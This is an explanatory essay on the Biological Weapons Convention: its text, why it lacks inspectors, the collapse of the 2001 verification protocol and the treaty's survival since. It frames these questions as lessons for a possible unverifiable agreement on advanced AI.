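# The Biological Weapons Convention as a model for an AI treaty that cannot be verified

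## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and why does it have no inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a treaty under which states give up biological weapons, meaning germs or poisons from living things that are intended to harm people, animals or crops. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a reference page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. No government today openly admits to having or wanting biological weapons.

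The Biological Weapons Convention has no body that checks whether its parties comply. In arms control, verification means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, that the parties to a treaty use to judge whether the others are complying. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to look for secret nuclear work, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send them to any member state to look for banned chemicals.

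An agreement between states to limit advanced AI might also be hard to verify, and the Convention can be read as either a precedent or a warning for one. As a precedent, it shows that Cold War rivals could ban a weapon less than three years after the first draft, without settling how to inspect each other, and that almost every other state would later join them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) read it as a warning in *Governing dual-use technologies*, which compares five international security arrangements for lessons on AI. They concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the Convention. Their main evidence is the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which came to light through defectors rather than through the treaty. Because AI may have great strategic value, they think effective verification will probably have to be the foundation of any agreement about it.

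Which reading is fairer depends a good deal on why the Convention has no inspectors. Governments that could have had inspections but decided they did not need them set a different example from governments that saw no way to get them.

### What the parties promise

The Convention has only 15 articles. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* gives the full text and a history of the negotiations. Article I contains the main ban. Each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of things. The first is biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include "prophylactic" (disease-preventing) and "protective" uses. The second is any weapon, equipment or means of delivery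 designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents by purpose and quantity instead of listing forbidden germs. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A plant may lawfully grow the anthrax bacterium to make vaccine, in amounts that fit the doses it supplies. If the army fills bombs with bacteria from the same fermenter, the state has broken Article I, even though the equipment is unchanged. The state would also be in breach without any bombs if it built up a stock far larger than any vaccine maker or laboratory could use.

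This wording doesn't go out of date. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban applies to a microbe discovered after 1972, or one assembled in a laboratory, as soon as a state makes it for a hostile purpose. If the treaty had listed banned agents instead, the parties would have had to keep agreeing on additions.

The drawback is that much of the evidence for a breach lies in what people intend. The same equipment, materials or knowledge can serve peaceful or hostile ends, which is called dual use. A camera above a fermenter would record the same scene either way. An outsider can measure quantities, but the quantities that matter are small. When the United States decided to destroy its biological weapons, its stocks included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare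 Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified American documents.

The word "protective" blurs the line further. A state may study dangerous germs to defend against them, and its laboratories need germs to test masks, detectors or vaccines. When President Richard Nixon limited American biological work to defence in 1969, his order still allowed work on offensive uses where defenders needed it, as Wampler notes. An offensive programme, meaning state work to develop or produce biological weapons, can therefore look much like a defensive one until it begins large-scale production or fills munitions.

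Article I does not mention using the weapons. The final text drew on a Soviet draft that had no article on use, and the Americans decided not to insist on one. Henry Kissinger explained why in the spring of 1971, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*. He reasoned that a state that may not make or possess a weapon cannot use it. The negotiators addressed use in the preamble instead, where the parties call it "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". In 1996 the parties confirmed that they regard any use as a breach of the convention.

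Article II required each party to destroy its weapons, or turn them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. Article III forbids passing them to anyone or helping anyone to make them. Article IV requires each state, through its own constitutional procedures, to take any measures necessary to stop such work on its territory or under its control. In practice, each government polices itself. In January 1976, for example, the heads of all American federal departments and agencies certified to the president, without any foreign official taking part, that they had been in full compliance on 26 December 1975, the nine-month deadline.

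In return for giving up biological weapons, Article X promises the parties the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. The parties also agree to carry out the treaty without hampering anyone's economic or technological development. This gives countries with little biotechnology of their own a reason to join. But Article X is in tension with Article III, which forbids states from supplying equipment for weapons, because the same fermenter can be used for weapons or medicine.

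Articles V and VI cover suspected violations. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult each other and cooperate in solving any problem that arises, directly or through international procedures. Under Article VI, a party that believes another has broken the treaty may complain to the United Nations Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

### What the treaty leaves out

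The convention creates no inspectorate and gives no party the right to visit another's laboratories. It does not require states to declare what they hold, and it sets up no standing scientific body to tell them what new techniques make possible. Article XII provides for a review conference, which must take new science into account. These conferences, which UNODA says are meant to happen every five years, are too infrequent to keep up with biology.

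The complaint procedure does little to make up for the lack of inspectors. A state that complains to the Security Council should bring "all possible evidence", but the treaty gives it no means of gathering any, so it has to rely on its own spies and satellites, or on a defector. The Council then "may" investigate, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, so a complaint against any of them had poor prospects from the start. Three of the five, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States, were also the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official documents and had to ratify it before it could come into force. Only Russia has ever lodged a complaint, in 2022.

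Inspections are also hard to add afterwards. Under Article XI an amendment needs the acceptance of a majority of parties, and even then it binds only those that accept it. A state with something to hide could simply decline. (A draft addition with declarations and visits did get a long way before the United States rejected it in 2001.)

The Convention is therefore an unverified treaty, one with no agreed checks. A treaty can be unverified merely because nobody made the effort to set up checks. It is unverifiable only if no procedure acceptable to states could reliably check it, which depends on the science and on how much intrusion governments will accept. The documents from 1968 to 1971 show what the negotiators believed about whether the Convention could be verified.

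### The Geneva Protocol and the British proposal

The Convention grew out of an older and weaker rule, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which followed the gas warfare of the First World War. The Protocol prohibited only the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American disarmament agency, told senators at a closed hearing that states could still research, produce and stockpile these weapons, and could retaliate if attacked. The hearing was later printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). Some states had explicitly reserved the right to retaliate. In Hansard (1968), the record of the British Parliament, a government spokesman confirmed that both Britain and the Soviet Union had done so. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

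On 6 August 1968, British diplomats at the disarmament talks in Geneva circulated a working paper listing the Protocol's defects. Many states had never joined, and the English and French texts differed over which gases they covered. The word "bacteriological" might not cover every kind of microbe, and "in war" might not cover every kind of fighting. Worst of all, as long as states could make these weapons for retaliation, somebody might one day use them on a large scale.

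The British remedy was to deal with chemical and biological weapons separately. Armies had used gas on a large scale, and some governments believed they had to be ready to use it again, if only because an enemy might. There was also a dispute about tear gas, which police used every day. Germ warfare raised fewer such difficulties. It had never become an established way of fighting, and the British wrote that people regarded it with "even greater abhorrence" than gas. That abhorrence was an early form of what scholars now call a taboo, a shared belief that a weapon is illegitimate in itself, which makes states avoid or hide it even where it might be useful.

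The British wrote in the paper that verification, in the sense usual in disarmament talks, was "not possible" for either chemical or biological weapons. They argued that medicine and veterinary science needed the same organisms as germ weapons, and that anyone could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or makeshift laboratory. That left a choice between writing new obligations that nobody could strictly verify and "doing nothing at all", while the risk and the fear of germ warfare grew.

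The British still wanted some checks on the ban. They suggested that a body of experts under the United Nations might investigate when one state made a plausible case against another. They also wanted to ban research aimed at producing weapons, and to open suspicious research to international investigation and, as far as national security and trade secrets allowed, to the public. One of several wordings they offered for the ban on production would have covered production "on a scale which had no independent peaceful justification", an idea that survives in Article I. The final text includes neither the ban on weapons research nor the body of experts.

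Britain turned the paper into a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament the same day that it would ban the production and possession of biological weapons as well as their use, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. The Soviet Union and its allies responded in September with a draft that also covered chemical weapons. Their representative argued that the Protocol had always treated the two together, and that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race.

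### Nixon gives the weapons up

The United States changed the negotiation by acting alone. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for a review of American policy on chemical and biological warfare because he expected criticism of the programmes, already fuelled by the Vietnam War, to grow. The review ran from May to November. On 25 November Nixon unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare and ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The formal order, the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), replaced the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" with separate terms for the chemical warfare programme and the biological research programme. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins.

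In public, Nixon said the decisions would sharply reduce the chance of any nation ever using such weapons. William Safire, the speechwriter who drafted the announcement, recalled a blunter private explanation many years later in a newspaper column, *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*. "We'll never use the damn germs," Nixon had said, so they were no good as a deterrent. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." This is one man's memory of a conversation, but it fits the advice reaching the White House. Wampler describes studies that Meselson gave Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use. The president's science advisers had also recommended getting rid of them. When the question of toxins came up, the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, but the military chiefs thought only one agent in the toxin programme,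 a non-lethal one, was worth developing further.

Meselson's testimony explains some of this lack of interest. Symptoms appear a day or more after an attack, too late to stop advancing troops, so planners thought of germs mainly as a strategic weapon against large areas. A well-fitting gas mask gives good protection if there is warning. Since an epidemic might spread well beyond its target, planners considered only diseases they believed would not pass from person to person.

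The evidence suggested that the weapons worked. Meselson put on the hearing record a teaching table, based on invented diseases, in which one aircraft sprayed 1,000 square kilometres and caused casualties among 25 to 60 per cent of the people there. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, the arms-control scholar Jonathan Tucker wrote that secret field trials had demonstrated that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, and that American planners plausibly feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear arms. On his account, the United States renounced the weapons partly to mislead other countries into thinking they were not worth pursuing.

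Tucker's account and Safire's are more compatible than they first appear, because a weapon can be terrible and still add very little to the power of a country that already has thousands of nuclear warheads. Nixon's reasoning was that biological weapons added little to American power. That reasoning had much less force for a government with no nuclear weapons, or for one that expected to find a military use for germs that the Americans had not found. Nixon also enjoyed the politics. The next day he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on the achievement, to impress on them that Lyndon Johnson could never have managed it.

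### The Soviet reversal

The talks stayed deadlocked for more than a year because the Soviet Union and many non-aligned states still insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Then, on 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a draft similar to the British one, covering only biological weapons and toxins.

It is less clear why they did so. Michael Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, told Kissinger that same day that Moscow apparently assumed the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, since the Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted at such a link. A letter to Meselson the following week from the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) passed on another explanation, that the West refused to ban chemical weapons for now and the Eastern countries had decided a partial agreement was better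 than none. Both accounts treat the move as a diplomatic concession, but neither helps much in judging whether Soviet leaders meant to keep the treaty. Their later conduct gives good reason to doubt that they did.

The American reaction is better documented, and it most directly explains why the treaty has no inspectors. Kissinger told Nixon that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. Both relied on complaints, which would be investigated under the United Nations. Inspection could not be effective without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons were in any case of "questionable utility". All the agencies therefore considered the complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". The treaty would also bind other countries to a policy that the United States had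 already adopted on its own.

The "hence" does not follow from that premise alone, because the only system on offer may still not be good enough. Kissinger's argument also needs the other two premises, that the weapons were not worth much and that the United States had already given them up. Given both, the United States would have lost nothing it still wanted if the treaty failed.

The British thought strict verification was impossible because germs are so easy to grow. Kissinger conceded that inspectors might succeed if they could go almost anywhere, but he assumed that neither superpower would let them. On his view, the Convention was unverifiable in 1971 because governments would not tolerate such inspections, and what governments will tolerate can change.

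Still, the British had reason to worry. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of germs and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. According to Wampler, the store included 100 grams of anthrax and could have sickened or killed millions of people. Foreign inspectors were unlikely to have done better at getting rid of it than a president with full authority over the agency.

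Negotiations moved quickly after the Soviet Union submitted its draft. The two superpowers submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971, and on 16 December the United Nations General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate, and passed its own law against biological weapons the following year. China took no part in the negotiations and called the result a "sham", complaining that it did not ban chemical weapons. The US Senate delayed its approval until December 1974 because of an unresolved argument over whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

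In 1968 the British judged that neither a chemical nor a biological weapons ban could be verified in the usual sense. For chemical weapons, governments treated this as a reason to wait. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States argued that states would not give up their chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. The same governments went ahead without that assurance for biological weapons, which they expected to miss less. A treaty banning the production of chemical weapons did not come into force until 1997, and it provided for inspectors.

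## Why did the 2001 plan for inspections fail?

Governments returned to the question of inspection at the Convention's third review conference in September 1991. Some wanted to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. The United States blocked them, arguing that compliance was extraordinarily hard to check and that no international body could do it. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the US delegation to the talks that followed, gives the American account in *The BWC Protocol*. As a compromise, the parties asked a group of government scientific experts, which became known as VEREX, to study possible checks as a purely technical matter.

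### From VEREX to the composite text

The experts met four times and finished in September 1993. VEREX's *Summary Report* (1993) covers 21 possible on-site and off-site measures. The experts agreed that the measures could, to varying degrees, raise confidence by making biological work more transparent, but that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considered the agreed report a significant step. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, and thinks the exercise mainly gave supporters of a negotiation something to do until American policy changed. Both readings are fair, because experts can agree that checks would help without agreeing how much help is enough. Governments were still arguing about that in 2001.

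American policy changed under President Bill Clinton. His administration still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the Convention, but it thought a more modest agreement could deter some violations by making biological work more transparent. Other governments had new reasons to try, because they had learned of the Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes and, in 1993, had begun signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provided for inspections. In September 1994 a special conference of the Biological Weapons Convention's parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a protocol, a legally binding supplement that would leave the original ban unchanged.

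At that conference the United States proposed mandatory measures, including visits at short notice, and wanted commercial and academic laboratories to be open to investigation as well as government ones. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes the proposal at length because the United States later argued against much of it.

Every party had to agree to the group's mandate, so the mandate also covered subjects that had little to do with detecting violations. Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria", and developing countries on measures to carry out Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

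The talks began in 1995 and involved about 55 of the Convention's parties, which numbered 143 by 2001. From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", with square brackets around whatever was still in dispute, and it eventually ran to 343 pages. On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to end the deadlock with a 210-page "composite text" that offered a compromise on the open points (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). This composite text is the 2001 protocol that the United States rejected.

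### How the checks would have worked

The protocol would have created an organisation with a small permanent staff, and its work would have started from annual declarations. Every member state would have listed four kinds of site: those working on biodefence, laboratories with high or maximum containment, places handling particular agents and toxins, and plants producing microbes. Edward Lacey, a State Department official responsible for verification, described the scheme at a hearing in July 2001, later printed as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). He pointed out that the list had to be selective, because a list of every site with usable equipment would have included brewers, yogurt makers and many university laboratories.

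The organisation would then have visited some of the declared sites, chosen at random. According to Pearson and colleagues, a state would have received at most seven of these "transparency visits" a year, each by no more than four people for no more than two days. The host would have decided what the visitors could see. The visitors were meant to help keep states honest in their declarations, not to search for weapons.

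If a declaration looked wrong, or a state seemed to have left out a site it should have declared, other members could ask about it in writing and then at a meeting. If that did not settle the matter, a visit to the site would follow. The state could offer the visit, but the scheme also allowed for one it had not offered, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*.

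Under the 2001 plan, a state that believed another had broken Article I could have requested a challenge investigation, either at a particular facility or in the field where people, animals or plants had been exposed to a suspicious agent. The members would then have voted on the request. James Leonard, a retired American ambassador who had worked on the Convention in 1970 and 1971, told the House hearing that the threshold for allowing or stopping an investigation would have been a half, two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the circumstances. No single government would have had a veto like the one five states hold in the Security Council. Investigators on site would have been subject to "managed access", under which a host may refuse a particular request if it finds another way to answer the question behind it.

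### Too many sites, too few visits

The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July 2001, hoping to finish before a review conference in November. Over the first two days, speakers representing more than 50 of the 55 or so states at the talks backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final deal. On the third day Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said that the United States could not support it, "even with changes". A senior official told reporters that day that an American policy review had found 37 problems, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) prints Mahley's statement in full.

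Mahley argued first that no list of relevant sites could be complete or stay accurate. The United States estimated that it had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities that might be relevant to the Convention, and they often opened, closed or moved.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the negotiators had wanted to list only the most relevant sites, not all of them. National surveys had shown that these were few. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Pearson and colleagues added that the United States had argued for fewer biodefence and production sites on the list, and had largely got its way, before complaining that the list was incomplete.

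Mahley counted the places where a state could make a weapon, while his critics counted the most natural places for a weapons programme. Mahley's larger number matters because a government that wanted to cheat could use a brewery.

Mahley also argued that the visits would deter no one. States would declare an almost random selection of the relevant sites, and inspectors would see only a random sample of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also go to countries with a lot of biotechnology, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

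As Pearson and colleagues pointed out, it was unfair to call the declarations "random", because their categories built on the yearly declarations that the parties had agreed in 1986 and 1991 with American support. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a global treaty that inspected only the suspects. The small number of visits was harder to defend. They assumed that there would be 2,500 declared sites worldwide and that inspectors would visit 3.6 per cent of them a year. That comes to 90 visits a year, or one visit to an average site every 28 years. A weapons programme hidden at a declared site would have had roughly a three-in-ten chance of a visit in its first decade, and its managers would have controlled what the inspectors saw.

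Mahley would have been right if the protocol had relied on random visits alone, but its defenders saw it as a system whose parts supported one another. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an unsigned editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, said the aim was to make any government that considered cheating less certain that it could keep the work hidden. On this view, inspectors only have to add to the ways a secret might come out, without having to prove that a laboratory is innocent.

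Leonard made the same case to Congress. He agreed that the protocol could not detect a secret programme with high confidence, but argued that it would make cheating riskier. A government that hid the work at a declared site would have to worry about leaving traces, and one that hid it elsewhere would have to worry about a defector whose story might prompt an investigation. He thought foreign governments also tended to overrate American intelligence, which would add to their worry. Even Lacey, who saw no verification value in any protocol, accepted that challenge investigations could generally help to deter cheating. He doubted that they would find much, because the suspect could clean up in the time it took to approve an investigation and send a team.

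John Bolton, the American under secretary for arms control, took the opposite view of deterrence that November, telling the review conference that the protocol would give cheats a "safe harbor" and everyone else a false sense of security. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) answered in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that cheats would probably not join, since membership would raise their risk of exposure. Leonard thought so too. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of false security, but it also means that inspectors would seldom have visited the countries that most worried Washington. The protocol's benefit would have been to make staying out look suspicious, whereas a government can join the Convention itself without exposing anything.

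### The comparison with chemical plants

Much of the protocol's design came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mahley thought this was the basic mistake. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, he said, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them. The ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so those plants need equipment that an inspector can recognise. States could therefore declare all of the plants, inspectors could visit them regularly, and an undeclared plant would be suspicious in itself. None of this was true of biology. Dando and Whitby (2025) record that years later he still called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the talks.

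Pearson and colleagues thought Mahley had idealised the chemical treaty. States need not declare plants that make less than a set amount of a listed chemical, or plants that could make one but don't. Iraq had made chemical agents as it needed them, by methods that did not fit Mahley's description. The two treaties also overlap, since both cover toxins. Chemical inspectors were far from visiting every plant regularly. The figures below cover routine inspections of industry and other peaceful sites. Pearson and colleagues took them from the chemical inspectorate's plans for 2000, except for the last row, which is their own estimate for the biological protocol.

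| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections planned in a year | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals (mainly warfare agents) | 35 | 25 | 70% |
| Schedule 2 chemicals (close ingredients, limited commercial use) | 178 | 67 | 38% |
| Schedule 3 chemicals (large-scale industrial use) | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| Other organic chemical plants | about 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Sites declared under the 2001 protocol | about 2,500 (assumed) | about 90 | 3.6% |

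So the biological scheme would have been less extensive than the chemical one in the areas where the chemical scheme was strongest, but more extensive where the chemical scheme was weakest. Mahley's description fits the top half of the table fairly well but fits the bottom half badly.

However, the table leaves out most of what chemical inspectors were doing. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin, they completed their thousandth inspection in June 2001, and by late August 649 inspections had been at places connected with actual chemical weapons, such as stores and destruction plants. Several states had admitted to having chemical weapons, so inspectors could count them and watch their destruction. No party to the Biological Weapons Convention had declared a stockpile, so biological inspectors would have had only the harder job of looking for weapons that a government says do not exist.

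No drafting could have removed the difference in scale between chemical and biological weapons, either. Lacey told Congress that an army needs many tons of a chemical agent for a significant capability, but only pounds of a biological one. The equipment would fit in a small space inside an ordinary building, with no visible sign outside.

### Biodefence and trade secrets

Mahley's remaining objections concerned what inspectors might learn at innocent sites. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country at the talks. Two weeks earlier, he had warned Congress that detailed declarations might give terrorists or hostile states a "roadmap" to American weaknesses (International Information Programs, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). In Geneva he said that narrow declarations would let a cheating state hide work at sites it did not have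 to declare, while broad ones would expose too much.

Pearson and colleagues found nothing in the protocol's text that required a state to reveal a vulnerability, and noted that other countries with biodefence programmes were content with it. They also thought the United States already published more about its programme than any other country. But on 4 September 2001, the New York Times reported that the United States had been secretly working on a more dangerous strain of anthrax, a germ factory built from commercially available materials, and a test version of a Soviet germ bomb. In the CBW Conventions Bulletin, Graham Pearson quoted the newspaper's report that officials called the secrecy of such projects a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

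That suggests a worry Mahley did not spell out. The government regarded these projects as defensive, but declaring them would have invited other states to question that. The Bulletin's editors saw this as a reason to declare them, since a government that learns of such a project from a leak will suspect worse.

There was at least some evidence on trade secrets. Mahley argued that a drug company's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and that even the layout of its equipment can help a rival. A firm that used its right to hide these things might look guilty. But Pearson and colleagues listed eleven practice visits between 1996 and 2000, in countries from Australia to Iran, which in their view had shown minimal risk to commercial or security information. They compared the seven visits a year with the 22,000 inspections a year that the US Food and Drug Administration already carried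 out. They also quoted Mahley's testimony from September 2000 that the United States had not lost sensitive information through chemical inspections, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biology.

The American government had never held an official practice visit at an American drug company. Mahley told the House hearing that publishing the results would have given one firm's information to its competitors. That concern was understandable, but without practice visits the United States, which had the most to lose, had little direct evidence of how large its losses would be.

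### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward disputes that the United States caused the protocol to fail. He argues that some governments had joined the talks to weaken the Convention, and that the consensus rule would have let them hold out until they succeeded.

Russia is Ward's main example. Its delegates proposed to define more than a dozen of the Convention's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes", and to set amounts of each germ that a laboratory could hold without question. This would have replaced the general-purpose criterion with a list and numerical limits, and a state could have worked on weapons unchallenged by staying below those limits. Russia also wanted to bar evidence from defectors and opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Ward suspected that Russia was trying to protect an illegal programme inherited from the Soviet Union.

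Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to get rid of the export controls coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western states that limit sales of equipment and germs useful for weapons. Under their proposal, a seller would have had to accept the buyer's written assurance of peaceful use. If the seller refused, a panel of experts could have overruled it, and the seller might have had to reveal secret intelligence to win its case. Developing countries also proposed that requests for technical help take priority over random visits, so a year with many requests could have had no visits at all.

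Tóth's text left most of this out, which in Ward's view was why it could not succeed. Russia and China wanted to remove the investigation of outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. On 4 May 2001, a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old rolling text.

Statements by the same governments in July suggest the opposite. The Bulletin reported from Geneva that Russia was ready to complete the protocol that year, Iran was ready for "give and take", and India was asking only for "limited adjustments". Whitehair and Brugger cite an official close to the talks who said that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol. But newspapers had been reporting since April that Washington would probably say no, and a government that expects someone else to block a deal loses nothing by praising it.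 Iran's willingness to give way on exports, for example, was never tested.

Ward shows that agreement was far from certain, but not that failure was inevitable. He notes that radical states had challenged the chairman's compromise in the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks, extracted some concessions, and then settled, although he thinks the dissatisfaction was much greater in the biological weapons talks. He also admits that the American government was too divided to lead from 1995 to 2000, when one faction wanted something close to the chemical weapons model and another wanted a much smaller protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the text as well. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the text.

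The other states could have tried to go ahead without the United States, and Pearson urged them to. The protocol needed 65 ratifications, which would have taken years and left time to persuade the United States to join. Most were unwilling. Japan, which regretted the US decision, said that American participation was imperative. The delegates spent their last weeks on a report of the session but couldn't agree on that either, because the United States would not accept any wording that named it or referred to "a delegation". The talks broke up in the early hours of 18 August. Nobody has withdrawn the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties set up their present forum without affecting it, as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes.

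### Biology or politics?

A change of government or a better draft can remove a political objection. Only objections based on biology would make the Convention unverifiable whatever governments wanted.

Judging by what Mahley said in public, most of the 37 problems are unlikely to have been of that kind. The dispute over export controls was about trade, not whether inspectors could find a weapon. Secrecy about biodefence was a choice, and other countries with such programmes chose differently. The worry about trade secrets was about what inspections might cost companies. Negotiators had kept the number of visits small and given hosts control over them as concessions, some of them to the United States. According to Pearson and colleagues, the Americans also proposed in February 2001 that field investigators should look at buildings only from the outside. The United States thus helped to weaken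 the draft and then rejected it as too weak, which does not show that a stronger one would fail.

But three of the American points do come from biology: the small scale of a weapons programme, the dual use of its equipment, and the speed with which a violator can clean up. Together they mean that an inspection that finds nothing proves very little, however good the inspectors are. Leonard objected that the chemical and nuclear treaties also depend on intent and deal with dual-use technology, yet work reasonably well. He still accepted that biology was much more difficult.

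Mahley went further, saying that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and had concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If that was true, the Convention could never be verified. His statement gave no details of the analysis, and the claim that inspections would produce nothing useful is hard to defend. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had found far more material for growing microbes than the country could explain, and the Iraqis told them that somebody had added a zero to the order by mistake. The inspectors could tell that this explanation was absurd even though they could not observe Iraq's intent. However, Iraq had just lost a war and had to let them in, and no government at Geneva was offering that kind of access.

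Biology therefore made it impossible for inspectors to certify that a state has no biological weapons. American officials under both Clinton and George W. Bush considered the Convention unverifiable in that sense, and the evidence supports them. Biology did not rule out the lower standard that the Bulletin's editors and Leonard had in mind, under which checks make cheating riskier. Leonard said that he and his colleagues had thought verification impossible when they were negotiating the Convention, but that by 2001 he thought it only extremely difficult. The Convention went without even this weaker verification because governments could not agree on terms, and the United States ended the attempt.

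## How has the Convention survived since 2001?

The review conference of November 2001 nearly collapsed as well. On its last day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the delegates could agree only to suspend the conference for a year. When they returned in November 2002, they put the protocol aside and settled for a programme of yearly meetings. No state has withdrawn from the Convention.

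There is good evidence that the Convention is still in force and that states keep joining it. People who say it has endured may also mean that its members obey it, but there is much less evidence for that, because nothing the parties have set up since 2001 checks what happens in laboratories.

The treaty text was the easiest part to preserve because Article XIII gives the Convention unlimited duration. It stays in force without renewal, even if a conference goes badly.

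### Members, meetings and a staff of four

The Convention grew from 143 parties in 2001 to 189 in 2025. Comoros joined in February 2025 and Kiribati in May, which brought in the last of the Asia-Pacific countries, according to Richard Guthrie's report *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). Egypt, Israel and Syria, which are not parties, have each attended at least one meeting.

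The Convention's membership has grown partly because a government that never wanted biological weapons gives up nothing by promising not to make them, and may get training or equipment in return.

Since 2003 the parties have normally met every year between review conferences. In 2006 they created the Implementation Support Unit to run the meetings, recruit new members and collect the declarations that parties send one another each year. The unit is based in the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office, but the parties pay for it. In 2022 they raised its staff from three to four, according to the unit's background document for a UN conference on the Middle East (2025). The unit's mandate runs only from one review conference to the next, so the parties have had to renew it three times. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the Convention's yearly budget at $1.4 million,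 less than his estimate of what an average McDonald's restaurant cost to run.

National laws perform some of the functions that an international body might have performed. Article IV already called for such laws, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every UN member, whether or not it has joined the Convention, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A UN review in 2022 found that 185 of the 193 member states had sent the first report that the resolution requires, 124 had sent further information and 38 had sent a plan of action. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), who cite these figures in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, attribute the gaps in reporting more to overstretched ministries than to political resistance.

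These figures count reports, so they do not show whether the laws are enforced. The laws are also aimed mainly at private individuals. They may stop a terrorist or a rogue scientist, but they are a weak barrier to a secret biological weapons programme run by the government that wrote them.

### When one party accuses another

Article V commits the parties to consult one another, and the review conferences of 1986 and 1991 set out a procedure for doing so. Any party that suspects a breach can ask for a formal meeting of all the parties, and governments have used this procedure twice.

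In 1997 Cuba became the first party to call a meeting over an alleged violation. It accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that ruins crops, from an aircraft over Matanzas province in October 1996. The United States replied that the aircraft was a State Department crop-duster on an authorised flight across the island, and that the pilot had released smoke to make it visible to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva in August 1997, and several submitted written assessments. In December the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. The insect was already spreading through the Caribbean, so an outbreak alone was weak evidence of an attack, and the meeting had no investigators to send. Both countries were heard, but the parties never ruled on the charge.

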